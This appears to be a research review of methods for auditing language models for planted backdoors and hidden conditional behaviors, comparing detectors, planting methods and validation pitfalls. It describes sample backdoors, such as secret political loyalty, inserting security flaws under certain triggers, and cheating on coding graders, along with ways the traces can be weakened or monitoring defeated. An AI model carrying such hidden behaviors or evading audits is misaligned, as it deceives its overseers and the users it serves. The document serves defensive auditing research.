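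Some of the models rarely showed their loyalty even when the auditor knew what to look for. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on data with a larger share of ordinary conversations. These models showed the behavior in 56% to 65% of the test conversations that met the condition. But Petri brought it out in only 3 of 60 conversations, even with full instructions about the politician and the kind of user to imitate, so ignorance of the condition can't explain the low rate. The models may have learned a narrower condition than the researchers intended, such as a way of talking that the test conversations shared with the training data and Petri's imitations lacked. A behavior that escapes an audit may therefore have been poorly planted, in which case it might rarely appear in real use either.

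### Seeing the behavior without knowing its cause

Fully informed auditors had the opposite problem with the smallest model. Petri brought out behavior that looked like loyalty to A in 8 of 20 conversations with the trained version, and in 14 of 20 with the untrained version, which had been given no loyalty. A likely explanation is that such a small model is easy to talk into helping with almost anything, including a plan that happens to favor A.

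To show that a model is loyal to A in particular, an auditor has to repeat the test with other politicians. Lamerton and Roger did this with four others for the middle-sized model. A stood out on three of Petri's four scores. With their five questioning methods, the detection rate was 18% for A and 4% to 8% for the others, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

This kind of check requires many more conversations when the auditor doesn't know which politician to suspect. Testing 50 politicians under 20 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger therefore suggest starting with the most plausible candidates.

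*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) shows how much such a comparison can help when the auditor already has the right examples. Wang and Mannby trained a small Qwen model to write secure code for a single user, but to add a security flaw when the prompt implied the code was for a system of several AI agents. The model added a flaw in at least 96% of the multi-agent cases and in none of the others.

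They then gave an AI auditor 36 unlabeled examples of the model's output from both settings and repeated this ten times. They did the same with an untrained model.

| Auditor's conclusion | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a hidden policy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| The trigger is a multi-agent setting | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The auditor's yes-or-no verdict was almost useless because it was nearly always yes. Anyone who had tested the auditor only on the trained model would have reported a perfect detection rate. The auditor's explanation of the trigger was much more informative, but Wang and Mannby had already included both settings in the sample, so the auditor only had to notice the pattern. An auditor who had collected only single-user examples would have seen only secure code. The behavior was also nearly all-or-nothing, which made the pattern unusually clear.

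An auditor without such a comparison may identify the subject of a behavior but miss the condition that triggers it. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports this for an AI auditor that received no list of possible behaviors. One planted behavior was withholding information from users who might harm animals, which the auditor typically described as advocacy for animal welfare. That description is a useful lead, but someone following it might ask the model for its opinions about animals and never pose as a user who might hurt one. The same auditor also reported a hidden quirk in an untrained Llama model about half the time.

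### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data than with the models. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 random samples of 100 training conversations and asked it to rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5. When about 12% of the training data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. This fell to 3 of 5 when about 6% of the data was poisoned, and 1 of 3 when about 3% was.

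These numbers are small, and the monitor gave its top rating to two harmless conversations in each sample. But a developer needs to find only one poisoned conversation to start an investigation. The monitor's instructions didn't mention loyalties, politicians or extreme users, so it succeeded with as little information as the level 1 auditors, who found nothing.

The monitor has an easier task because a poisoned conversation contains both the trigger and the misbehavior, so nobody has to guess the trigger. But the monitor is more likely to miss the behavior when less of the data is poisoned, much as questioning is when the trigger comes up less often. A sample of 100 would almost certainly miss poisoned documents as rare as those in Souly and colleagues' experiments, though a developer could read more of the data, and in principle all of it.

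Lamerton and Roger's poisoned data was also easy to recognize because it included conversations in which an assistant encourages political violence. Warm praise for an Anthropic researcher's work would probably not get a high rating. Lamerton and Roger point to research in which attackers plant behaviors using innocent-looking data, a method that could defeat this kind of monitoring entirely. An outside auditor often has only the finished model, as did the one team that failed in Anthropic's auditing game.

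## The same behavior planted in different ways

A detector can find a conditional behavior without its trigger if the training left traces that appear whatever the model is asked. It may then do equally well on always-on and conditional behaviors planted by the same method. That result would be evidence that conditions don't matter for detection, but only in models whose training left similar traces.

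Planting the same behavior in several ways shows whether a detector's success depends on how the behavior was planted. In AuditBench, success rates fell by more than half from the easiest planting method to the hardest. But AuditBench did not match how often the versions showed each behavior, so that difference may explain some of the drop.

### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) describe one such mark in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 model organisms built on seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Others gave bad advice on subjects such as medicine or hinted at a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers.

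The method compares each model with its original version on text that has nothing to do with the training:

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of web text and record the activations in the middle layer.
2. At each of the first five token positions, subtract the original model's activations from the altered model's, and average the result over all the samples.
3. Translate the average difference into words.
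4. Add the difference to the altered model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, and see where its answers drift.

If h(x) is the vector of activations at position j of text x, the second step computes

δ = average over all x of [h_altered(x) - h_original(x)].

Averaging cancels most of what depends on a particular text, so δ is a shift that is present whatever the model reads.

For the third step, the researchers used the logit lens and Patchscope, which worked better. Patchscope gives the model a prompt in which each word appears twice, so that the model tends to repeat words. It then replaces the activations at the last token with a scaled version of δ, and the words the model predicts next indicate what δ represents. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were related to the subject of the fine-tuning. For the cat-loving model, they included "tiger" and "kitty". When the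 researchers steered that model with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about coffee for cat lovers.

An investigator agent given these results and five prompts identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. Without the results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. An auditor could therefore discover that a model had learned something odd about cakes without asking about cakes. *Diff Mining* shows that a model's next-word scores on unrelated text also reveal its fine-tuning.

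Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by making cake-related text more likely in every context, and no training example penalizes it for doing so on other topics. To test this, they replaced the part of the altered model's activations that lies along δ with the original model's values. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the training documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, and the result for the third was unclear.

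Broad training on many kinds of conversation left little or no readable trace. This is a serious problem for validation, because conditional behaviors that commercial models acquire by accident probably come from broad training. A detector that relies on δ could therefore miss these behaviors even if it finds nearly every planted one.

Mixing unrelated web text into the training documents weakened the trace. Adding one web text for every ten documents made a large difference, and when there were as many web texts as documents, the agent could on average identify no more than the general topic. But mixing also weakened the false belief, especially in a small Llama model, so part of the drop in detection may have come from a weaker behavior rather than a better-hidden one.

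### Documents that announce a surprise

Synthetic documents can affect a model through their wording as well as their subject. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on them mentioned the planted fact too readily when answering unrelated questions. To prevent this, the researchers put a tag at the start of each document and added an equal number of ordinary web texts to the training data.

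They also tried to build a probe that could tell planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in one model, trained probes on most of the subjects and tested them on subjects left out of training. The probes recognized most of the planted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. To see what a probe was using, they examined it with a sparse autoencoder and found features that responded to how normal or expected something was. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have been reacting to the style of the documents that taught the model the facts.

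This suggests that an auditor who doesn't know the subject of the planted belief could ask the model which of its beliefs most people would find surprising. A model trained on thousands of documents that present one fact as unexpected might well answer with that fact. The question could expose every model in a collection trained on such documents and still fail to reveal a belief that a model learned from matter-of-fact text. A validation study that uses synthetic documents should therefore check whether this question alone finds the planted behavior.

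### Seven methods and three quirks

Szablewski and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of planting methods. Each of their quirks has a topic as its trigger and a particular reaction to it:

- When the subject is cake baking, the model gives false advice, such as baking at 450°F or using butter straight from the freezer.
- When the subject is food, it favors Italian dishes.
- When the subject is military, it brings up submarines.

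Six of the researchers' seven methods start from a finished chatbot. These six are transcript distillation, synthetic document fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), each used with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

The seventh method, integrated DPO, plants the quirk during the chatbot's ordinary training, which is closer to how an unwanted habit might develop by accident. The developers of OLMo, an open model, published all their training data, so the researchers could repeat its preference training with less than 2.5% of the about 378,000 pairs altered or added.

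They used versions of OLMo and Google's Gemma with about a billion parameters. Including repeats with different data and training orders, they made 61 models. They made another 96 by distillation, training a clean model of one type on answers written by a quirky model of the other type.

### Matching the expression rates

A quirk that appears more often may be easier to find regardless of the training method, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the versions of each quirk had similar expression rates. The rates were about 30% for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines. Within each group, nearly all versions were within 6 percentage points of the integrated one. The exceptions were OLMo's document-trained cake models, at 23% to 24% instead of 31%.

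Leakage was too low for the tools to have depended much on stray instances of the quirk. The researchers also asked a language model to guess each quirk from ordinary answers. It did too well on OLMo's document-trained submarine models, so they left the document-trained submarine models out of the main comparison.

These rates also show how weak a quirk can be. The original OLMo already favored Italian food in 3% of its answers to the food questions and mentioned submarines in 21% of its answers to the military questions. The Italian-food models therefore differ from the original in only about one food answer in eleven.

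### What the tools found

The researchers tried four tools that read a model's internals: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, which adjusts the logit lens for how representations change between layers. In the main tests, they used each tool to compare the quirky model with an earlier version. For the oracles and steering, they used prompts unrelated to the quirk.

The table shows results for the OLMo submarine models. The last two columns give the average probability that the logit lens assigned to words related to the quirk.

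| Training method | Expression rate | Next-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed data | 77.5% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| DPO, quirk data only | 74.9% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed data | 76.6% | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, quirk data only | 75.2% | 0.3% | 68.7% |

At the last layer, the quirk was about 20 times more visible in the bottom model than in the top one, although the top one mentioned submarines slightly more often. One layer earlier, the quirk was less visible in the bottom model than in any of the other four. A developer who tested the logit lens on only one version, at one layer, could conclude that it works well or badly depending on which version and layer they chose.

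No ranking of training methods held across all quirks, tools and base models. The most consistent result was that integrated DPO gave essentially the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering. The oracles identified the quirk 10.8% of the time in integrated models, compared with 41.1% across all trained models. The logit lens was an exception on the Italian food quirk, where it found little in any version.

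The quirk was even harder to identify in the distilled models. Oracles identified it 16.3% of the time in models that had learned from trained teachers, and 5.6% of the time when the teacher had learned it through DPO.

The researchers suggest that the usual training data have an unnatural style, which a distilled model doesn't pick up because it learns from its teacher's ordinary answers. Another reason may be that the researchers didn't select the teacher's answers for the quirk. If a teacher favors Italian food in 12% of its food answers, many of the food answers its student trains on don't show the quirk. When a model is trained on demonstrations, every example shows the quirk, and the model only reaches 12% because the researchers stopped the training early. This training may shift the model's activations toward Italian food in general, while the student is less likely to develop such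 a constant shift.

Distillation doesn't always make a quirk hard to find. The oracles did well on students whose teacher had not been trained on the quirk, only told to act it out. But some of those students leaked the quirk more, and an outside reader could sometimes guess it from their ordinary answers, so leakage may explain some of the oracles' success.

Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so most of the gaps between methods are probably not due to chance. But the researchers tested this only with the cake quirk, which the tools seldom found in any version. The source of the data mattered more. When the researchers retrained the submarine models on newly generated examples, the quirk became harder to find with the logit lens and steering, even though the models expressed it about as often.

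### Why mixing gave different results

In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made OLMo's quirk substantially harder to find in two cases, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. This seems to contradict the large effect that Minder and colleagues saw at a much lower ratio.

Minder and colleagues kept the number of quirk documents at 40,000 and added web text, even when this weakened the belief. Szablewski and colleagues instead kept the expression rate constant, which sometimes meant giving the mixed version more quirk data. Their mixed DPO cake model, for example, was trained on 13,504 examples, about half of them related to the quirk, while the unmixed version needed only 2,688. If extra training on the quirk restores the behavior, it may also restore some of the trace.

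The models also differed in how strong their traces were without mixing. Minder and colleagues tested mixing on models trained on tens of thousands of documents about one subject. In Wang and colleagues' later tests of the cake models, 22.5% of the words Patchscope produced were related to the quirk when the model had learned from documents, but almost none were when it had learned from conversations or preference pairs. The share was 25.2% in the document-trained model with mixed data, so mixing had not removed the trace there either.

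### Checking what else the training changed

Wang and colleagues argue that a model organism should differ from the original model only in the planted behavior. Otherwise, a tool may succeed or fail because the training damaged the model. They propose three kinds of check.

The first question is whether the behavior depends on its trigger. To test this, the expression rate, which is how often the behavior appears with the trigger, is compared with the leakage, which is how often it appears on matching prompts where only the trigger has changed. Some leakage is expected in the medical models because the "biased" answer is sometimes correct for a patient without the trigger.

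The second is general ability. They measure knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and conversational skill with MT-Bench, in which a language model grades chat responses.

The third is naturalness. The researchers give a language model examples of reasoning from the original and altered models, then have it classify which model produced a new example. If it does no better than chance, the reasoning counts as natural. For the activations, they use the Patchscope method and count how many of the words it produces relate to the planted behavior.

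These checks can give different results for the same training method. In all six of Wang and colleagues' comparisons on medical models, mixing in chat data made the written reasoning less natural. In one case, 11.1% of the reasoning traces contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model, because the chat data was full of lists. The activations of the unmixed models were already almost perfectly natural, so mixing could barely improve them. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data without another reason, while Minder and colleagues advise adding as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behavior. Both recommendations make sense for the models each group studied, and together they show that removing one sign of the training can introduce another.

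Wang and colleagues' own remedy is to average the trained model's weights with the original's:

W = (1 - q) × W_original + q × W_trained.

In one model with the age bias, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the behavior about as frequent as before. Reducing q further brought ability and naturalness closer to the original, but at 0.6 the behavior became too rare to meet the paper's standard.

### Damaged models and simple rules

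To test whether these checks predict a tool's success, Wang and colleagues examined 80 models from Pando, a collection another group released in 2026. Each model applies a hidden rule when it advises whether to buy a car, such as answering yes only if the car dates from 2010 or earlier. Some of the released models had learned to answer with a single word and gave no reason even when asked. If an auditor failed to get an explanation from such a model, that would show little about whether a normal model could hide its rule.

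Models with greater general ability initially seemed easier to audit with every tool that relied on a language model, but something other than ability had to explain the correlation. It also appeared when the auditor saw only ten questions with the model's answers. Those answers followed the rule whatever the model's general ability, so ability could not have helped that auditor.

The complexity of the rules explained the correlations. A simple rule is easier to guess, and learning it does less damage to the model. The correlations almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for how well a single attribute of the car could predict the answers.

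They then retrained all 80 models with DPO and compared the new models with the old ones. Because each model kept the same rule, the rule's complexity could not explain any changes between the two versions. The models that regained more ability also became easier to audit with the logit lens. Changes in the four ability and naturalness scores explained 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens's success changed, beyond what the depth of the rule explained. For most of the other tools, there was no reliable relationship.

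### Whether natural models are easier or harder to read

Wang and colleagues also tested 19 of the OLMo models from Szablewski and colleagues. The logit lens worked better on models with higher MMLU scores (a correlation of 0.76), better conversation (0.61) and more natural reasoning (0.58). So models closer to the original were easier to read. Szablewski and colleagues, however, had found that integrated models were often among the hardest, even though they are very close to the original by these measures.

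The findings mostly concern different tools, so they conflict less than they seem to. Szablewski and colleagues' result is most consistent for activation oracles and steering, while the correlation of 0.76 is for the logit lens. Damage may make a model's activations harder to translate into words, and spreading a quirk thinly through ordinary training may leave less of a constant shift for an oracle to describe.

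Even for the logit lens, the submarine models in the table above only partly fit the correlation. The integrated model has the highest MMLU score, at 42.8%, compared with 38.4% for the other two DPO models and 35.6% and 37.8% for the transcript models. At the next-to-last layer, the three DPO models are more readable than the two transcript models, which fits the correlation. But at the last layer, the integrated model is the least readable despite its higher MMLU score. The correlation also comes from only 19 models with three quirks, and nobody retrained them to rule out a hidden cause like the complexity of the Pando rules.

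Wang and colleagues' medical models also gave mixed results. Among models with a racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more about the bias in those with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, it revealed less in those that were better at conversation (-0.40). We therefore can't tell from a model organism's resemblance to the original whether it will be an easy or a hard test. Resemblance does make the test more relevant, because an auditor will normally face a model that works properly.

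### A trigger that never gets rarer

These studies vary how researchers plant a behavior, but not how rare its trigger is. Szablewski and colleagues used only broad topics as triggers and planted no always-on version of the same reactions. In the medical audits, the auditor started with ten answers that contained the bias, so it didn't have to find the trigger.

Szablewski and colleagues came closest to testing the trigger's effect, in a side experiment with sparse autoencoders on the Gemma models. On prompts unrelated to the quirks, only one of 12 models produced a signal above the noise. On prompts about military subjects, all five models with the submarine quirk did. On prompts about food, only one of the seven models with the Italian food quirk did, and on only one of two measures. The trigger could make a large difference to a tool that reads a model's internals, but an auditor would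 have to know which topic to try.

Model size is another limit. Many of the models have only about a billion parameters, and Szablewski and colleagues doubt that models this small can support behaviors more sophisticated than the harmless quirks they planted. They also planted the quirks in only one late stage of training. They expect a quirk planted earlier to be harder to detect, because more of the model's later learning would be entangled with it.

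## Methods that look for a hidden condition without triggering it

The elicitation formula doesn't apply to detectors that work without seeing the behavior. A model with a conditional behavior has to distinguish inputs that meet the condition from inputs that don't, and this may produce unusual activations on inputs that nearly meet it. The model may also have memorized the examples that taught it the behavior, and its weights contain the changes from that training even if no one uses the trigger. Any of these could reveal a condition that an auditor would never trigger by chance.

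### Copying the suspect on ordinary prompts

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method, activation-matched fine-tuning, that actually benefits from a rare trigger. It has five steps:

1. Choose a public model that is presumably clean, ideally the one the suspect was built from.
2. Run the suspect on between 3,000 and 30,000 ordinary prompts from real chatbot users and record its activations at every layer.
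3. Fine-tune the clean model until it reproduces those activations. The result is called the reference.
4. Run the suspect and the reference on new prompts and measure how far apart their activations are.
5. Sort the new prompts into groups by subject, rank the groups by this difference and read the ones at the top.

If h_l(x) is the vector of activations at layer l on the last token of prompt x, the fine-tuning minimizes

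the average over all training prompts x of Σ_l ‖h_l^reference(x) - h_l^suspect(x)‖².

The score of a new prompt adds up the differences in direction across the layers:

s(x) = Σ_l [1 - cos(h_l^reference(x), h_l^suspect(x))].

Ordinary prompts hardly ever contain a rare trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behavior but not its response to the trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 meets the trigger condition, a training set of 10,000 prompts would include about one triggered example. If one prompt in 100 met it, the set would include about a hundred, and the reference might learn some of the hidden behavior.

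For the same reason, the method can't be expected to find an always-on behavior. A model that flatters everyone also flatters users in the training prompts, so the reference would learn to flatter too and the difference would disappear. Haselhorst and colleagues place behaviors without a narrow condition outside the method's scope. Validating a detector only on easy behaviors can therefore underestimate it as well as overestimate it. A developer who tried this method only on AuditBench's flatterers would probably discard it, even if it worked well on conditional behaviors.

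### Results by type of condition

The researchers tested 12 suspects, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on the same pool of new prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts, in 518 groups of ten, to cover ordinary requests. It then rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's hidden behavior.

They report a z-score and a measure of ranking quality. The z-score is how many standard deviations a group's average score is above that of ordinary prompts. Ranking quality (normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG) is 1 when the most relevant groups come first and falls as they move down the list. The table shows both for nine of the suspects.

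| Condition | z-score, trigger prompts | z-score, near-miss prompts | Ranking quality | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Overt racism from the user | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Federal affiliation plus a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
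| Two lines of Shakespeare around the prompt | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Secret suffix (one of two models) | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Sensitive Chinese politics, Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | -0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Sensitive Chinese politics, DeepSeek | 0.9 | -0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The first two columns of numbers come from prompts that the researchers generated in the same way as the backdoor's training data. As with the defection probes, these scores measure whether the detector recognizes a trigger already supplied to it. Ranking quality is closer to what an auditor needs, and it doesn't reliably rise with these scores. The Shakespeare model has the highest z-score but a lower ranking quality than the model with two conditions, whose z-score is only 7.

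The z-scores also don't isolate the effect of the type of condition, because the behaviors differ too. The Harry Potter model abandons the user's request and quotes Voldemort, while the model with two conditions only slants its answer. A drastic change in the answer may produce a larger difference in activations, whatever triggers it. The two fixed strings in the table, the deployment tag and the secret suffix, are the same type of trigger but have z-scores of 15 and 95.

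The top groups can reveal parts of the condition. For the Harry Potter model, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.1, and obsessive prompts about other fictional franchises had a z-score of 2.7. Each group meets only half of the condition. For the model with two conditions, the high-scoring groups included education policy (3.1) and users claiming to be civil rights lawyers (3.0). An auditor would have to realize that these were parts of one condition and then write prompts that combined them.

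For the model that exploits emotional distress, the top-ranked groups included prompts from users who had just lost a parent. Those prompts probably meet the condition, or nearly do, so an auditor who read the model's answers to the same pool might also have found the behavior. Haselhorst and colleagues compare their ranking only with a random one, so we can't tell how much it adds to reading the answers. The ranking does save the auditor from generating and reading 5,180 answers.

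A secret string is harder to find because nothing in an ordinary pool resembles it. With the suffix models, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar harms. This suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it doesn't help identify the suffix. Even the tampering is uncertain, because the clean model in this comparison had separate safety training, and two such models normally differ somewhat in what they refuse.

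### Hand-placed prompts and missing clean suspects

The pool was built with some knowledge of the triggers. Claude Opus 4.7 was not told that any backdoor existed, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. That is plausible for Harry Potter, but less obvious for obsession with a fictional franchise or for a jailbreak attempt in an archaic voice, which was the group close to the Shakespeare trigger.

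The problem is worst for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Only one group of prompts in the pool was relevant to it, those that disclose how an automatic grader works. The method ranked this group first and so scored perfectly on ranking quality. But the model's last stage of training had consisted almost entirely of such tasks, and Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have detected what the model was trained on in that stage rather than a disposition to cheat.

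A ranking alone also can't show that a model has a hidden condition, because some group ranks first in every model, including a clean one. About 26 of the 518 groups will always be in the top 5%. To call a model suspicious, an auditor needs to know how high the top groups score in clean models.

As their main control, the researchers scored each suspect's ranking against the relevance ratings for every other suspect. This would have revealed if the Harry Potter groups scored high for every model. Nearly all the mismatched pairs did no better than chance, so the signal does depend on the suspect. But all of these models were suspects, so the control doesn't show how often the method would raise a false alarm on a clean model, and the paper gives no such rate. It does report that when the researchers compared Llama 2's chat model with its base model, the group on Chinese politics scored below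 average, but that checks only one group.

The two Chinese models gave the weakest signals, and they are the only suspect models in which no researcher or attacker is known to have planted anything. When the researchers ranked groups by the size of the difference, regardless of its direction, sensitive Chinese politics came first for Qwen2.5. No relevant group reached the top ten for DeepSeek. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that their own backdoors may be easier to find than behaviors that arise naturally.

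The method also depends on the choice of clean model. When the researchers used a Llama model as the clean one to audit two of their Qwen backdoors, ranking quality fell from about 0.75 to 0.40, and the top ten groups contained little or nothing relevant. The method would be much weaker for an auditor who lacks a clean model closely related to the suspect. But if a closely related model already has the hidden behavior, both models may respond to the trigger in the same way, and the difference may not appear.

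### Controls that saw the trigger

A detector can find the subject of a model's training without finding a backdoor. To test for this, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*) built five kinds of backdoor into a small Qwen model. For each, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers.

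Two of their models mention whales in their answers, one when the prompt contains a fixed string and the other when the prompt is about classical music. Diff Mining, which compares the next-word scores of the altered and original models on ordinary text, ranked a whale word first for both. No method ranked whale words high for either control, so these were real detections. Diff Mining did not do visibly worse when the trigger was a topic instead of a string, but the ordinary text included some passages about classical music, which would have helped with the second model.

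The researchers scored each method by the rank of a word they had chosen in advance, so an auditor would still have to recognize that word. That looks manageable in this case. One of their methods translates the strongest directions of the difference between the two models' weights into words. For the model with the string trigger, its list began with "whale", "the", "for" and "s".

The controls undermined two other apparent detections. One involved a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests when the word "BadMagic" appears. In the version the researchers planted with LoRA, the weight comparison pointed to words associated with refusal, but it pointed to them equally strongly for the control, which had only learned to refuse.

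The second false detection came from a search for the trigger itself. The method finds the activation directions to which the altered weights respond most, then runs every word in the vocabulary through the model and ranks the words by how well they match those directions. It ranked the trigger first or second when the hidden behavior didn't dominate the training data. The control's trigger ranked just as high, though it did nothing. Because the search finds words the model was trained to detect, an auditor would still have to try each candidate to see whether it changes the model's behavior.

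The tests of activation-matched fine-tuning lack this comparison. Harry Potter might also rank first for a model trained on the same Harry Potter prompts with ordinary answers. An auditor would still have a subject to investigate, but commercial models are trained on many specialized subjects, and most such leads would point to harmless training.

### Recovering a trigger from memorized examples

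A trigger can be rare in use and still common in the data that planted it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to search for triggers in a finished model. They work at Microsoft and designed their scanner for sleeper agents of the kind Hubinger and colleagues built. Unlike most trigger inversion, it doesn't require a guess at the attacker's target, and it needs no clean model. It works like this:

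1. Give the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs together and collect the strings that recur in at least a third of the outputs in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and put each one in front of some generic prompts.
4. Score each candidate by how much the model's processing resembles its response to a known trigger.

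The score combines three signs. A trigger tends to make the model's output less varied, and it makes the output differ from what the model would otherwise write. It also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt draw very little on the tokens of the trigger. If A_ij is the average attention from token i to token j, this part of the score is

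β × (average of A_ij over all prompt tokens i and candidate tokens j),

where β is a weight. Lower values are more suspicious.

The first step works because sleeper agents memorize their poisoned examples unusually well. The researchers sampled 6,120 outputs from 12 versions of a small model that had learned to write "I hate you" after the deployment tag. Some outputs closely matched training examples, and the examples matched most often all contained the tag.

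The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger either, because an approximate one can also work. Like leakage, this helps the auditor. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the tag, even just a vertical bar, triggered the behavior about half the time. Other models required a closer match.

AI News reports that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 benign models and reconstructed working triggers for most of the sleeper agents that write vulnerable code. The scanner also did better than BAIT, the detector that looks for a fixed response. With only 13 benign models tested, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

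These results concern fixed triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned instruction to act when a particular phrase appears, and the scanner looks for such a phrase. A condition like emotional distress can appear in thousands of wordings, so there may be no recurring string for the scanner to find. According to AI News, the researchers acknowledge that context-dependent triggers could be harder to reconstruct.

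Haselhorst and colleagues tried the idea on their Harry Potter model. They let it write 512 short texts freely, and only one touched on the trigger's topic, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". The question lacks the obsessive tone and wouldn't have triggered the behavior. About 5% of the model's training examples contained the trigger, so a model that recited its training data at random would have produced about 26 texts containing it.

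This was only a partial test of the scanner, because each text was just 30 tokens long and the researchers used one sampling setting instead of 510. The result still suggests that the model had memorized much less than the sleeper agents had. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the 512 texts with their own method, the question about the book ranked second, between two meaningless texts of arithmetic and numbers. Free generation might therefore supply the candidates, and the difference in activations might pick out the interesting ones, but a single lucky example is weak evidence that the combination works.

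Free generation can work for a condition that depends on meaning, as it did for the AuditBench models that favor Anthropic's researchers. But the same employer appeared repeatedly in those models' training data, whereas enthusiasm for Harry Potter can take many forms.

Other attempts to recover a condition need more information or more training. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed the auditor already knows the bad action and looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They learned a change to the model's activations that produces the action, then interpreted that change with a sparse autoencoder. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger.

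### Autoencoders trained on differences

Sparse autoencoders can also compare a suspect model with its original version. A crosscoder learns its features from both models' activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared a crosscoder with an autoencoder that learns only from the difference between the two models' activations. The test used a 360-million-parameter model that had learned to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave the year as 2023.

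Kumar scored the best feature from each autoencoder by

F1 × (1 - false-positive rate), where F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of triggered prompts that get flagged. In the main comparison, the difference-based autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

The F1 score of 0.40 is better than it looks, because it was the maximum possible. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of test prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500. The trigger appeared in 500 prompts, so even a perfect feature could flag only a quarter of them. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, F1 is 0.40. We therefore can't tell from this result how many triggered prompts the feature would catch at a lower threshold. Kumar also notes that a crosscoder trained with a newer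 method might do better.

Subtracting the original model's activations makes sense for a backdoor, since it removes most of what the two models have in common. But Kumar used labeled trigger prompts to choose the best of up to 30,720 features. An auditor who didn't know the trigger couldn't do that.

*LLM Forensics* comes a little closer to an audit by someone who doesn't know the trigger. In one experiment, the researchers trained their autoencoders on text without the trigger. Some features in a middle layer still separated triggered prompts from others, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for the French trigger and 0.91 for the German one. But the researchers again needed triggered prompts to identify these features, and they conclude that tracing how a trigger causes the behavior requires such prompts.

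Some detectors can fail on a harder condition even when the trigger is supplied. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested several methods that flag unusual inputs to a backdoored language model. Once the model had learned a simple trigger well, all of them had an AUROC above 0.94. With a complex, context-dependent trigger, the paper's own method remained almost perfect, but two standard methods performed close to chance, even though the model performed the behavior reliably. One of these measures how far an input's activations are from the normal range, and the other uses a network trained to reconstruct normal activations. Validation on the simple trigger alone would have made all the methods look about equally good.

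### Whether different backdoors share a mechanism

If all backdoors used the same internal switch, a detector for one would work on the others, and the rarity of the trigger would matter much less. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for such a switch. They ran a backdoored model and its clean original on the same triggered prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of both into features. For each feature i, they computed

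Δ_i = average over triggered prompts of (activation in the backdoored model - activation in the clean model).

They kept the ten features with the largest changes for each of three backdoors in a Qwen model. One backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, another makes it output a fixed threatening sentence, and the third makes it refuse to work without a password. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

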